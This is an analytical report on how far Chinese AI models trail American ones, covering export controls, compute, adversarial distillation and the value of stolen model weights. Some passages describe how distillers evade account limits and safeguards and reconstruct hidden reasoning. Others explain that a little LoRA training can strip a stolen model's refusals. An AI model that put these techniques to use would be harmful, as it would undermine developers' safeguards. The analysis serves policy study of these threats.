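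The race looks much closer when the gap is measured in percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference on leading benchmarks at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. Stanford University's figure is 2.7%. These percentages can't be converted into months, because the gap depends on the test. V4 and GPT-5.5 were 6 percentage points apart on the science questions and 34 points apart on PortBench, and any gap shrinks on a test that both models have nearly mastered.

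### Kimi K3 and the months after it

Moonshot's own results showed K3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30 of 35 tests. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute responded with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", cited in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Other analysts disagreed, including Zvi Mowshowitz, whose *On Kimi K3* put the lag at four months or more, with six as his best guess.

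As scaling01 points out, 24 of Moonshot's 35 tests measured vision or agent skills, and none covered cyber or biology. K3 beat Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it trailed a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found K3 "significantly below" the newest frontier models in cyber. K3 had probably caught up in some kinds of coding, but not in general.

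The date of a comparison also matters. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* describes a cycle in which a leading company jumps ahead with a new method, then others work out how it did so and close the gap. A comparison made just after a Chinese release will therefore look better for China than one made just after an American release. SemiAnalysis also finds that the time open models need to catch up has halved with each generation, which would make a lead harder to preserve.

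The newest figures suggest that the gap has widened. In September 2026, the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index. By late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Part of this change came from new tests in the index on which Chinese models do worse. Epoch's estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind is better evidence, and it suggests that the gap has returned to its earlier average. Tom's Hardware mentions an estimate of a nine-month gap if American companies prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

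All these figures are based on release dates, so they exclude models that companies have but have not released. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its limited release. The scaling01 post suggests that the true gap could be about a month longer than release dates show, because American companies spend longer on safety testing.

### Before and after October 2022

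Epoch's averages start in 2023, so they can't be used to test the controls by comparing the gap before and after October 2022. There was also little to compare before then. OpenAI launched ChatGPT almost two months after the first controls, and ChatGPT persuaded DeepSeek's founder to work on language models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. A source told the newsletter that DeepSeek would otherwise probably be working on self-driving cars.

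Even a complete ban on chip sales would not have held back Chinese models at once. Suppose a follower has as much compute as the leader when a ban begins and buys no more chips. That day, it can still train a model as good as the leader's best. If the leader's compute then grows tenfold in 12 months, the follower has a tenth as much and, by the formula from the first section, is 12 months behind. If the follower has stockpiled enough chips to cover its next six months of purchases, it starts to fall behind six months later. The shortage takes longer still to show up in a released model, because a training run takes perhaps three months and is followed by testing.

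The ban on chip exports was far from complete, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, chips that Nvidia had adapted to stay just below the limits. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) criticises American officials for taking months to act on warnings about such chips. The success of Chinese models in early 2025 is therefore weak evidence about what strict controls would do.

RAND also argues that controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. Spending data in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) support this. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Both Chinese companies spent more on experiments than on final training runs, so a compute shortage would first reduce how many ideas they could test.

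RAND concludes that the controls have substantially slowed China's progress. This is an expert judgement, since there is no China without controls to compare with. Studies of individual firms also lack a comparison group of similar Chinese developers, because the chip rules cover every company headquartered in China.

A shortage of chips can also encourage developers to invent more efficient methods. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes how Chinese developers get more out of limited chips and memory, such as by using "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each piece of text. These methods offset part of the shortage but don't necessarily reduce the gap, because Chinese companies publish many of them and American companies can adopt them. Epoch adds that companies with far more compute, such as OpenAI and Google, developed many of the most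 notable advances, including the first reasoning models.

### Where the 13 months come from

80,000 Hours reports that researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind on compute alone. It does not give their calculation, but its other figures allow a reconstruction:

1. The United States has about 16 times as much compute as China.
2. Distillation closes roughly half the gap and is worth as much to Chinese companies as four times as many chips, by an Institute for Progress estimate.
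3. Because 4 × 4 = 16, a fourfold increase covers exactly half of a sixteenfold gap on the logarithmic scale of the formula.
4. The measured gap of six and a half months is the half that remains, so the full gap is 13 months.

These figures imply that each tenfold difference in compute corresponds to 13 / log10(16), or 10.8 months. They fit together so closely that the 13 months may just be the measured gap doubled. If so, the estimate isn't independent evidence that compute explains the gap.

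Two other estimates also suggest that the gap could roughly double if Chinese developers could not copy American work. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks that a lag of three to six months could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and 13 to 14 if it could not follow the United States at all. But ChinaTalk's estimate also includes methods that American companies have already proven, cheaper copies of their training data, and stolen secrets, so distillation alone would account for less than the added six or seven months. ChinaTalk also draws on the Institute for Progress, so the agreement between the figures is weaker evidence than it looks.

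### Controls, money and talent

The 13 months measure China's disadvantage in compute, whatever caused it. Chinese companies would have fewer chips than American ones even without controls, because they have less money. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a House committee, attributed the shortage to both the controls and the lack of money. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

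AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives figures that help separate the effect of the controls from that of lower Chinese spending. It tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and it cites reports that these companies spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. Together, these figures give the United States 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 times as much new compute as China. At 10.8 months per tenfold difference in compute, the results are as follows.

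| Cause | Factor in compute | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Lower spending | 4 | 6.5 months |
| Higher prices because of controls | 1.6 | 2.2 months |
| Both | 6.4 | 8.7 months |

On these numbers, the controls account for a quarter of the lead that compute provides. If a tenfold advantage in compute gave a 24-month lead, the upper value used earlier, the controls would account for nearly five months, but their share would be the same.

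The calculation probably understates the effect, because it assumes that Chinese companies would spend no more if they could buy freely. The Institute for Progress expected them to buy more than two million H200s in a year. At $30,000 each, two million would cost $60 billion, more than Alibaba's entire three-year plan. In the institute's scenarios for 2026, sales of the B30A would have reduced the American lead from 18 months to under seven, so by that estimate a complete ban adds more than eleven months to the lead.

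The lower estimate is for the effect of the leaky controls that existed in 2025, given the budgets companies had. The higher one compares a perfect ban with open sales and lets the difference build up over several years. A few months seems the more plausible estimate of how much controls have contributed to the gap researchers have measured so far. Future decisions about chip sales could have a larger effect.

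Talent also affects the gap. Young researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and Epoch thinks this helps explain why most Chinese researchers who join American institutions stay there. Shortages of money and talent widen the gap and would exist without export controls, so the size of the gap can make the controls look more effective than they are. Copying narrows the gap and can hide some of the controls' effect.

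### What Chinese companies say about chips

DeepSeek has acknowledged that it lacks the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Tang Jie of Zhipu, quoted by Epoch, said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that shortages of chips and good data led some Chinese labs to distil Anthropic's Claude instead of building their own infrastructure.

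Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful. He thought the world's leading AI company could be Chinese in three to five years, but said China would first have to make progress in advanced chipmaking, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

Executives have reasons to exaggerate a chip shortage, since it can excuse a weak model and help them argue for state support. DeepSeek's admission is more credible than most because it could drive customers away. Job advertisements are also useful evidence because companies write them to find staff, not to influence policy. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* looked at six companies and found that they still rely on Nvidia while exploring domestic chips.

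Given these sources, the controls very likely have some effect. The sources don't show how many months the shortage delays Chinese labs, and DeepSeek's complaint is about serving customers, not training. Anthropic goes further, claiming that compute is what limits Chinese labs, but it competes with them and wants stricter controls.

### Why the same gap counts as success and failure

Just Security cites the average gap of seven months as a lead that America's advantage in compute helps to sustain. Critics conclude from the same stable gap that the controls have failed. According to 80,000 Hours, Jensen Huang was among those who said the controls had failed after DeepSeek's breakthrough. The two sides disagree because supporters would expect a smaller gap without controls, while critics think the controls should have made the gap grow.

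We can't tell from a stable gap how much of it is due to the controls. By the formula, the lead stays constant if the compute ratio does, and grows only if the ratio rises. Epoch tentatively thinks the capability gap hasn't changed much because the overall compute gap hasn't either. The controls may have kept the ratio from falling, but it might also have stayed the same without them, because American companies kept outspending Chinese ones.

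The gap in capability can also grow while the gap in months stays the same. Mowshowitz calls the months "denser now". If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every eight months, a leader that is six months ahead can handle tasks 1.7 times as long as its rival can. If it doubles every four months, the same lead lets it handle tasks 2.8 times as long.

A change in the controls would be more informative than a stable average. The November 2026 rule restricts renting chips abroad, and Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu has already postponed releases because it has less access to them. If rented chips were important, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027, once the companies have finished the training runs already under way. But Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in the same autumn, so a longer gap could be due to either change. Comparing companies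 that rented heavily with DeepSeek, which is moving to Huawei's chips, might help, but they differ in other ways too.

### The best model and the most widely used one

A country whose best model is six months behind can be further behind, or less far behind, in its use of AI. According to Brookings, Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical products, partly because of government policy and partly because of the constraints they face. A factory that needs two years to reorganise its production around AI loses little by starting with a model that is six months behind the best.

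Chinese models lead on some measures of usage and trail on others. Mozilla counted seven Chinese models among the ten that developers used most through the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026. But OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI traffic, and closed models took 96% of the revenue there in mid-2025. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week.

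China's military and security agencies want AI for attack and defence, according to Chan. A six-month lag in the best model has little effect on a weapons programme that takes years to test and buy equipment. The gap of four to seven months in cyber capabilities has a more direct effect, because an attacker can use a new model as soon as it is available.

How many copies of a model a country can run may matter as much as how good the model is. As scaling01 notes, a side with a million of the latest chips in a war could run more copies of its models, and run them faster, than a side with older chips. Chip controls could therefore limit China's use of AI even if they did not delay its best model.

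## How followers catch up without stealing weights

Chinese models trail American ones by only about half the time that the difference in compute would predict. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers how a company with a tenth of its rival's compute might narrow such a gap. The company could invent more efficient methods, reproduce the leader's methods, or train its own models on the output of the leader's models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If a new method lets both sides do twice as much with every chip, a leader with 16 times the compute keeps its 16-fold advantage.

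### Inventing better methods

A follower can pass the leader only by finding something the leader doesn't have. People who expect this often argue that scarcity makes laboratories efficient. A company short of chips has to look for savings, and its small training runs make untested methods less risky to try. A company whose runs are many times larger loses many times more if a method fails, so it tends to keep to methods it trusts. DeepSeek's inventions fit this account. One of them, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory a model needs while it produces text.

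Epoch AI thinks the richer companies probably have the advantage. Researchers have to test whether a method that works on a small model still works on a large one, and a company with more chips can run more of these tests. Some inventions also save proportionally more compute as training runs grow, including the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

A shortage may well steer Chinese researchers towards efficiency without making them better at it overall than their rivals. AI Under Heaven says that Chinese laboratories lead the world in research on efficiency but mostly use it to build products that imitate American ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" if it did not close the gap between originality and imitation.

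### Reproducing the leader's methods

Once one company shows that something can be done, others know it is worth trying. Epoch AI's example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a similar program within seven months. The team's program scored about 80% on a standard test, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and probably took about half as much compute. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

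Methods are also hard to keep secret. Helen Toner, head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, said in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that an algorithmic secret may fit into a single sentence. Researchers often carry such secrets in their heads when they change jobs.

But ideas flow in both directions. American companies read Chinese papers, and researchers also move from poorer laboratories to richer ones. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. Epoch AI doubts that copying methods makes up for a tenfold difference in compute.

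*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At those rates, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could match one of the leader's models after 8 to 12 months. The estimate combines all causes of the fall, including distillation, so it doesn't show how much followers gain from copying methods.

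A follower can also save money by waiting. Frontier companies pay a premium for specialised datasets and for the simulated tasks on which they train models. Months later, suppliers often sell the same material to more buyers at much lower prices, according to ChinaTalk. The leader can't wait for those prices because it needs the material first.

### How distillation works

Distillation helps followers more clearly than either of the other methods. It usually goes like this:

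1. A developer assembles a large number of prompts, such as mathematics problems and coding tasks.
2. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, through the ordinary paid service. It records the answers and, where possible, the written reasoning behind them.
3. It throws out the bad answers. For code, a program can do this by running tests.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the teacher's text word by word.
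5. It usually continues with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks itself and training makes its successful approaches more likely.

In the technique Google researchers introduced in 2015, a teacher model computes a probability p(w) for every possible next word w, and a student model computes its own, q(w). Training reduces −Σ p(w) log q(w), which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. A paying customer normally sees only the word the teacher chose, so training has to reduce −log q(chosen word) instead. If the teacher gave two words similar probabilities, the student needs many examples to learn what the full probabilities would have shown in one.

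Developers routinely distil their own models. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and Toner says that academics often use distillation in research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry group, distinguishes these authorised uses from adversarial distillation. In the disputed cases, a company uses a rival's service to train a competing model, which the rival's terms forbid. This is not in itself a crime, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treat it as a breach of contract.

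DeepSeek collected about 800,000 worked examples from its own R1 model, roughly 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and used them to train several smaller models, which were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table shows their results on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students; MATH, a collection of competition problems; and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

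| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its score on AIME. It has learned little on GPQA, where guessing among four answers would yield 25%. Judging distillation by MATH alone would therefore understate how much ability is lost in a student a twenty-fifth of its teacher's size. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

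Small student models learn less from distillation, so a follower needs chips to benefit fully from it. The Institute for Progress (IFP) therefore argues that chip controls also limit what Chinese companies can gain by copying. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), similarly cites Anthropic's finding that large distillation campaigns take substantial compute. But the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that the teacher model produces its answers on American chips, which leaves the follower's own chips free for other work. It adds that once one Chinese developer has distilled a model, others can distil from the copy.

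### What distillation cannot do

A student model trained only to imitate a teacher model does best when its text is indistinguishable from the teacher's, so imitation can't make it better than the teacher overall. The student also arrives later. If the leader releases a model on 1 March, and a follower spends three months collecting its answers and two months training on them, the follower's model is ready in August at the earliest. By then the leader may have released another. AI Under Heaven observes that Chinese equivalents tend to appear four to six months after a new American model.

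To get further, the student has to learn from its own attempts. Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that most of the progress comes from this and that people have exaggerated the effect of distillation. In his account, distilled text mainly gives the student a start. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already solves at least a few of its tasks, because otherwise there is no success to reinforce. Once the student succeeds occasionally, repeated practice can improve its performance quickly. Developers use the student's own attempts at this stage because they can't tell from another model's answers which of the student's habits work.

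Millidge also argues that a developer could do without first training on a rival model's answers. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples, and it learned to reason, although less efficiently and with some odd behaviour. A rival's answers do little to solve the harder problems, which are building varied tasks, scoring answers reliably and stopping the model from cheating the scoring program. He adds that American companies also train models to imitate worked solutions, but they pay human experts to write them. Chinese companies could hire Chinese experts, but using a rival's model is far cheaper and easier.

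This is a good argument that Chinese progress would not stop without access to American models, but a weaker one that it would not slow. American companies now spend more than half their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times. If distillation gives a follower part of the result without that compute, it saves scarce chips, even though the follower could have managed without distilling. Millidge's own view is that companies distil because the alternatives cost more.

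### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax, which concentrated on coding tasks, accounted for about 13 million of them. Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that Anthropic reported DeepSeek had asked Claude to spell out its reasoning, which Anthropic normally showed only in summary. OpenAI and Google published similar complaints around the same time.

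Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, made the same charge in an April memo, writing that foreign actors were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts, and prompts designed to get around safeguards, to extract abilities from American models. He did not name any Chinese model, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*. He promised to share intelligence with American companies and to explore action against those responsible. A week before the memo, a House committee reported that Chinese firms kept their access through resellers and intermediaries even after American laboratories tightened their rules, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

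In July the White House said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 partly on data it had illicitly obtained from American laboratories, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against firms whose distillation amounted to intellectual property theft.

In its next report, in September, Anthropic said that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, far more than the 16 million in February. Alibaba accounted for over 151 million in three months, according to 80,000 Hours, or about 1.7 million a day. Most of these concerned software engineering and long tasks. According to ChinaTalk, Xiaomi instead collected coding sessions from its customers. Some accounts of the report count "messages" and others "exchanges". A prompt and its answer could be one exchange or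 two messages, so the comparison with February is only approximate.

In early September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI jointly warned that China-based companies were using distillation against American frontier models, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026).

### What outsiders have checked

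The counts come from Anthropic's records of its own customers, and the company decided which exchanges looked like distillation. No outsider appears to have verified the counts. Anthropic also competes with the firms it accuses, and it wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal.

Independent research has confirmed that distillation is common. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The records describe researchers using American models to write answers and code, companies building software to automate the work, and specialists preparing the results for training. They also show Beijing encouraging distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details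 Distillation for Military Use* draws on dozens of papers from 2024 to 2026 and finds distilled models in military and public-security applications. Much of this evidence concerns small, specialised models, so it reveals little about how Moonshot or Alibaba built their best ones.

The models themselves provide weaker evidence. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but a model could also learn that from chatbot text on the public internet. Analysts have compared the words that different models overuse, and their results might mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Epoch AI doesn't know how much weight to give this, and it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's data. The traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Moonshot's weights support part of the White House's account of the company, but they can't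 show where its training data came from.

Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no commitments. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai interpret the Kratsios memo as an attempt to keep access to frontier AI, and competition over it, in line with American interests. Few Chinese researchers see an ethical problem with distillation, since American companies built their own models on text they took freely from the internet.

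### How much of the gap distillation closes

Epoch AI estimates that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. Its developers also used other techniques, so sixfold is an upper limit on distillation's contribution. Another is GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI distilled from GPT-5. People comparing the two models' answers preferred GPT-5 only 56% of the time, although GPT-5-mini does noticeably worse on tests of factual knowledge.

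The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation is worth as much as four times the chips, which falls within this range and corresponds to six and a half months. On the same scale, a twofold gain would be worth about three months and a sixfold gain more than eight.

In August 2026 IFP also published different figures: a tenfold compute advantage, a lead of about eight months, and about seven more months if American companies could stop distillation. The seven-month figure came from an unnamed source in the American industry. If these figures belong together, distillation has the same effect as having about three times as many chips, instead of four. The two estimates are closer on months than on compute, but they may not be independent because the same institute published both.

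According to ChinaTalk, IFP based the fourfold estimate partly on the R1 experiments. Those experiments are very different from a Chinese company training a frontier model on Claude's outputs. DeepSeek could give its student models R1's complete reasoning, while Chinese companies often get only a summary of Claude's. The student models were also far smaller than a frontier model. On the other hand, they were trained on 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

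Another reason for caution is that these estimates leave no role for cheaper data, leaked methods or the skill of Chinese engineers. If compute alone would leave China 13 months behind and distillation recovers six and a half, then distillation explains the entire difference between those 13 months and China's actual lag. Toner told the Senate that several other such factors were at least as important, and that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies could follow so quickly. If she is right, either distillation is worth less than six months or China would be more than 13 months behind without any of this help. ChinaTalk's author leans towards the latter and suspects that the total benefit of following the United States is somewhat larger than six and a half months. Toner testified in April, before Anthropic reported the much larger campaigns, but she based her view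 on how models are built as well as on the number of exchanges.

ByteDance is a rare example of a company that stopped distilling other companies' models. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from doing so in July 2026. He argued that copying Claude would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap and was unlikely to put it ahead. The Information reported that he also wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. Zhang acknowledged that the ban was causing ByteDance to fall behind. One case isn't enough to estimate how many months distillation saves, but ByteDance has more money and chips than most Chinese developers, so its difficulties are evidence against Millidge's view that losing distillation would not matter much.

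Overall, the evidence supports an effect of several months, but the experiments are not precise enough to justify the figure of six and a half.

### Restricting access

American companies can make distillation harder by limiting what customers see and who can become a customer. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to detect attempts to extract it. In August researchers found a way around this protection, and both companies moved to block it. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic has also begun charging for requests that Claude refuses, so that failed attempts cost money. Its early estimate is that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%.

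Even such a large cut may leave enough exchanges to be useful. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 90%, it would still collect 15 million in three months, about as many as all three companies in the February report combined. After a 99% cut, it would collect 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train smaller models on R1's outputs. Each exchange would be less useful, though, without the model's reasoning.

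Distillers can replace some of the hidden reasoning. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved a lot. Resellers in China, known as transfer stations, offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their users' conversations as training data. Coding is especially hard to protect because a programmer's computer has to receive the model's instructions to edit files and run tests, so the sequence of actions stays visible even when the reasoning is hidden. Chinese models are also closest to American ones in coding, a skill that is useful for cyberattacks and for building the next model.

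RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, and that governments may need broader policies. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the plan Washington announced in the spring would worry Chinese laboratories. Toner and IFP both support a more modest proposal, which is to clarify competition law. American companies already tell one another about suspicious accounts, but their lawyers advise them to limit this in case it looks like collusion.

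Restrictions also reduce the leader's revenue. Anthropic's new measures might cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue, money that could otherwise pay for chips. Filters block some honest customers, because a business that sends thousands of similar coding tasks can look much like a distiller. The surest defence is to offer the best models only to selected customers, but this would lose far more sales and leave academics and independent testers with less to examine. Toner warns that companies must not use fears about intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks. Test results, safety plans and reports from whistleblowers reveal little about how to build a model, so a company can disclose them and still guard its methods.

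Chinese developers' dependence on American models also weakens the claim that delay in the United States gives China time to catch up. ChinaTalk considers a rule that makes American companies test each model for six more months before release. If learning from new American models saves Chinese developers about six months, the rule would set them back roughly as much as it appears to set back the United States. The true gap might stay the same or even grow, because the American companies would keep building in the meantime. The argument is weaker for a rule that slows development itself. It would also fail if Chinese companies learned to build models without relying on American ones, as ByteDance is trying to do.

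### The June 2026 directive

The US government has already restricted foreign access to American models once, for a different reason. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive requiring a licence before the company could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the stated concern was cybersecurity. Anthropic had said that an early version of its strongest model could find serious security holes in all the leading operating systems and web browsers without human help.

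Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no claim to compensation. The department authorised release to specific trusted partners the same month, according to a Mayer Brown briefing that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. The withdrawal of Anthropic's best models from general sale was temporary. By late 2026 the public could use Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model that led the Artificial Analysis index, according to Tom's Hardware.

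Such a licence requirement would also keep a model away from distillers, but the episode shows how blunt it is. A company that sells over the internet often doesn't know its users' nationality, and a Chinese firm that already hides behind proxies would not disclose it. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the sudden loss of access gave other countries a reason to depend less on American models. They suggest, among other things, keeping open-weight models as a fallback, and Chinese companies now make most of the best ones.

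Such a restriction also cannot keep a capability from a rival for longer than the leader stays ahead. IFP estimated in August that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. That left about four months to find and fix the software weaknesses such a model could exploit.

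## What a rival gains by stealing model weights

Stealing a model's weights gives a rival the original model, whereas distilling it produces an imitation, usually months after the original came out. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House select committee on China, warned five American AI companies that such a theft by China could wipe out the United States' lead at a click (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*). How much of the lead would disappear depends on what the stolen file contains, how fast it goes out of date and how many chips the thief has.

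### What the file contains

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, calls access to a model's weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes a more careful statement by RAND, that a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost "in some (though not all) cases". The thief pays nothing for the training run or the failed experiments that came before it, but does need a program that runs the model. A laboratory that already trains large models could probably write any missing software, because the sizes of the stored tables of numbers reveal much of a model's design.

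Developers prevent misuse partly with filters on their own servers, which check requests and answers, and partly by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. The filters stay behind when someone copies the weights, and a thief can remove the refusals with a little more training. One cheap method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. For a table of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it might train two thin tables, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096), and use:

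W′ = W + BA

W holds 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 65,000, or 0.4% as many. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that researchers used LoRA to strip the safeguards from Llama 2, an open-weight model Meta released in 2023, for about $200 in rented computing. Altering a current frontier model, which is much larger, would cost more, but still very little compared with training one.

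A rival that steals the weights also escapes the limits that paying customers face. It can see the model's complete reasoning and the probability of every possible next word, so it can distil the model into smaller ones far more efficiently than a customer can. The developer cannot monitor how the rival uses the model or cut off its access.

Stolen model weights do not include the training data, the simulated tasks used to train the model, or the records of what the developer tried and abandoned. A thief can train the stolen model further and improve it somewhat, but cannot learn from the weights how to build its successor.

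A rival that steals the weights also needs chips to run the model. Suppose a model has 2 trillion weights and each takes one byte. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so two servers with eight chips each can hold one copy, with a little memory left for running it. A few such servers might be enough for a team that looks for security holes in foreign software, but a service with hundreds of millions of users needs many thousands.

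### Released models, unreleased models and methods

If the leader already sells access to a model, a rival can rent it through resellers and distil it, which means training its own model on the outputs. Stealing the weights would also give the rival an exact copy, freedom from the safeguards and independence from the supplier. These gains are real, but smaller than the gap between the rival's best model and the stolen one suggests.

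An unreleased model is worth more to a rival than a released one, because theft is the rival's only way to use it. *Certified Safe* points out that a thief can take a model that nobody has yet put to use. Anyone who copied Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic's staff first used it would have had it six weeks before the first customers.

If a rule delays a model's release by six months for safety testing, the leader's customers have to wait, and so do rivals who want to distill the model. But a thief who already has the weights can use the model during that time. *Certified Safe* proposes that regulators approve a developer before training starts, partly to protect against theft. Approval just before release would come too late, because the weights could already have been stolen.

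Stolen weights give the thief a model immediately, whereas a stolen algorithmic insight brings no benefit until the thief completes a training run. But the insight improves every model the thief trains afterwards. If a tenfold difference in compute is worth 12 months, a method that doubles what each chip can do is worth 3.6 months. The thief keeps that gain until it would have discovered or read about the method anyway.

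### How long a stolen model helps

A simple model, which is this report's own and not taken from the literature, shows how the value of stolen weights fades. The leader improves steadily, and the rival's own programme always produces models that are L months behind. The rival then steals the leader's best model and starts to use it at once. After t months the stolen model is t months out of date. The rival uses whichever model is better, so its lag is:

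lag = min(t, L)

With a lag L of 6.5 months, the rival is level on the day of the theft and three months behind after three months. After 6.5 months its own programme has produced a model as good as the stolen one, and the theft no longer helps. One theft therefore helps for at most L months, and on average it halves the lag during that time.

The further behind a country is, the longer it benefits from stealing a model's weights. If its own programme trails by three years, a single theft improves its position for three years, provided it can get the chips. Weight theft could therefore matter more to a state without a frontier laboratory than to China.

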